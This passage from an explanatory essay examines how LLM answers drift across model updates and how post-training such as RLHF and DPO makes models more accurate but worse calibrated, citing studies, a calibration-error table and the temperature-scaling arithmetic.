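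On five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 gave far more scores of zero than usual. At its highest effort setting, the share of zeros rose to 14.3%, from 2.5% on the other days before the release. The model then returned to normal, and nothing in the interface showed the change.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a larger shift in how Grok 4 rated a pseudo-scientific text. In October 2025, its scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, they were all between 70 and 75. Scores from the programming interface (API) averaged about 25 both times. The web version had become very consistent, but neither its earlier scores nor the API scores would have predicted the new ones.

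API users can also see sudden changes. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on the same materials-science predictions for 18 months and found that one update sharply changed a model's error within a day.

Predictions for groups of models may stay accurate longer than predictions for one model. The pooled answers in Parikh's census barely changed in three months, but two releases of DeepSeek's V3 line had different modal answers in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because Parikh took only eight samples per category and the later release's answers varied widely.

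### The cost to calibration

Suppose a model's preferred answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer in seven samples out of ten, the samples reflect the uncertainty. If tuning makes it give that answer every time, a forecaster can predict the answer perfectly, but the samples no longer reflect the 30% chance that it is wrong.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among questions with a modal share of 70%, for example, the modal answer should be correct 70% of the time. Base models have a reason to learn this. Take a set of questions with two possible answers, where the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time, and let q be the probability it gives that answer. Next-token training minimizes

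loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.6. Training that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one maximizes

average reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. The first kind of training preserves the doubt and the second removes it.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated. Casper and colleagues noted that RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. The model's accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF.

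Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration by sampling 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouping them by meaning. They then compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer was right. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base model or the SFT-only version.

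Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, sometimes in the other direction, with agreement understating accuracy. When base models reasoned first on grade-school math problems, their most common answer to a problem was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right, so zero is perfect. The table shows four of the models.

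| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

All six models were more accurate but worse calibrated after tuning. Their average calibration error rose by about 16 percentage points. Most of that increase came from the training itself, and about 3 points came from the chat format.

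A user could instead ask the model to rate how likely its answer is to be right, but the tuned models' ratings were overconfident too. The models rated an answer as more likely to be right when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

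Raising the temperature can sometimes restore the uncertainty lost in tuning. In the 2022 experiment, a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the RLHF model's calibration on several tests. This would be expected if tuning mainly sharpens the original probabilities. For example, raising probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the power 2.5 and rescaling them gives 0.89 and 0.11. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses that sharpening, but it can't reverse a change in which answer is most likely.

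Any remaining spread in a model's answers can still be a useful sign of error. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that the answer entropy of Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong, although the two ranges overlapped. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards tends to weaken this signal, so *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an extra reward for correct replies that agree with the other samples and incorrect replies that disagree with them.

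Other models' answers barely vary across samples. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model answered survey questions in the role of different people, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57 of 100 combinations, it gave the same answer every time. Its next answer in those cases would be easy to predict, but the samples don't show how real people matching the same description might disagree.
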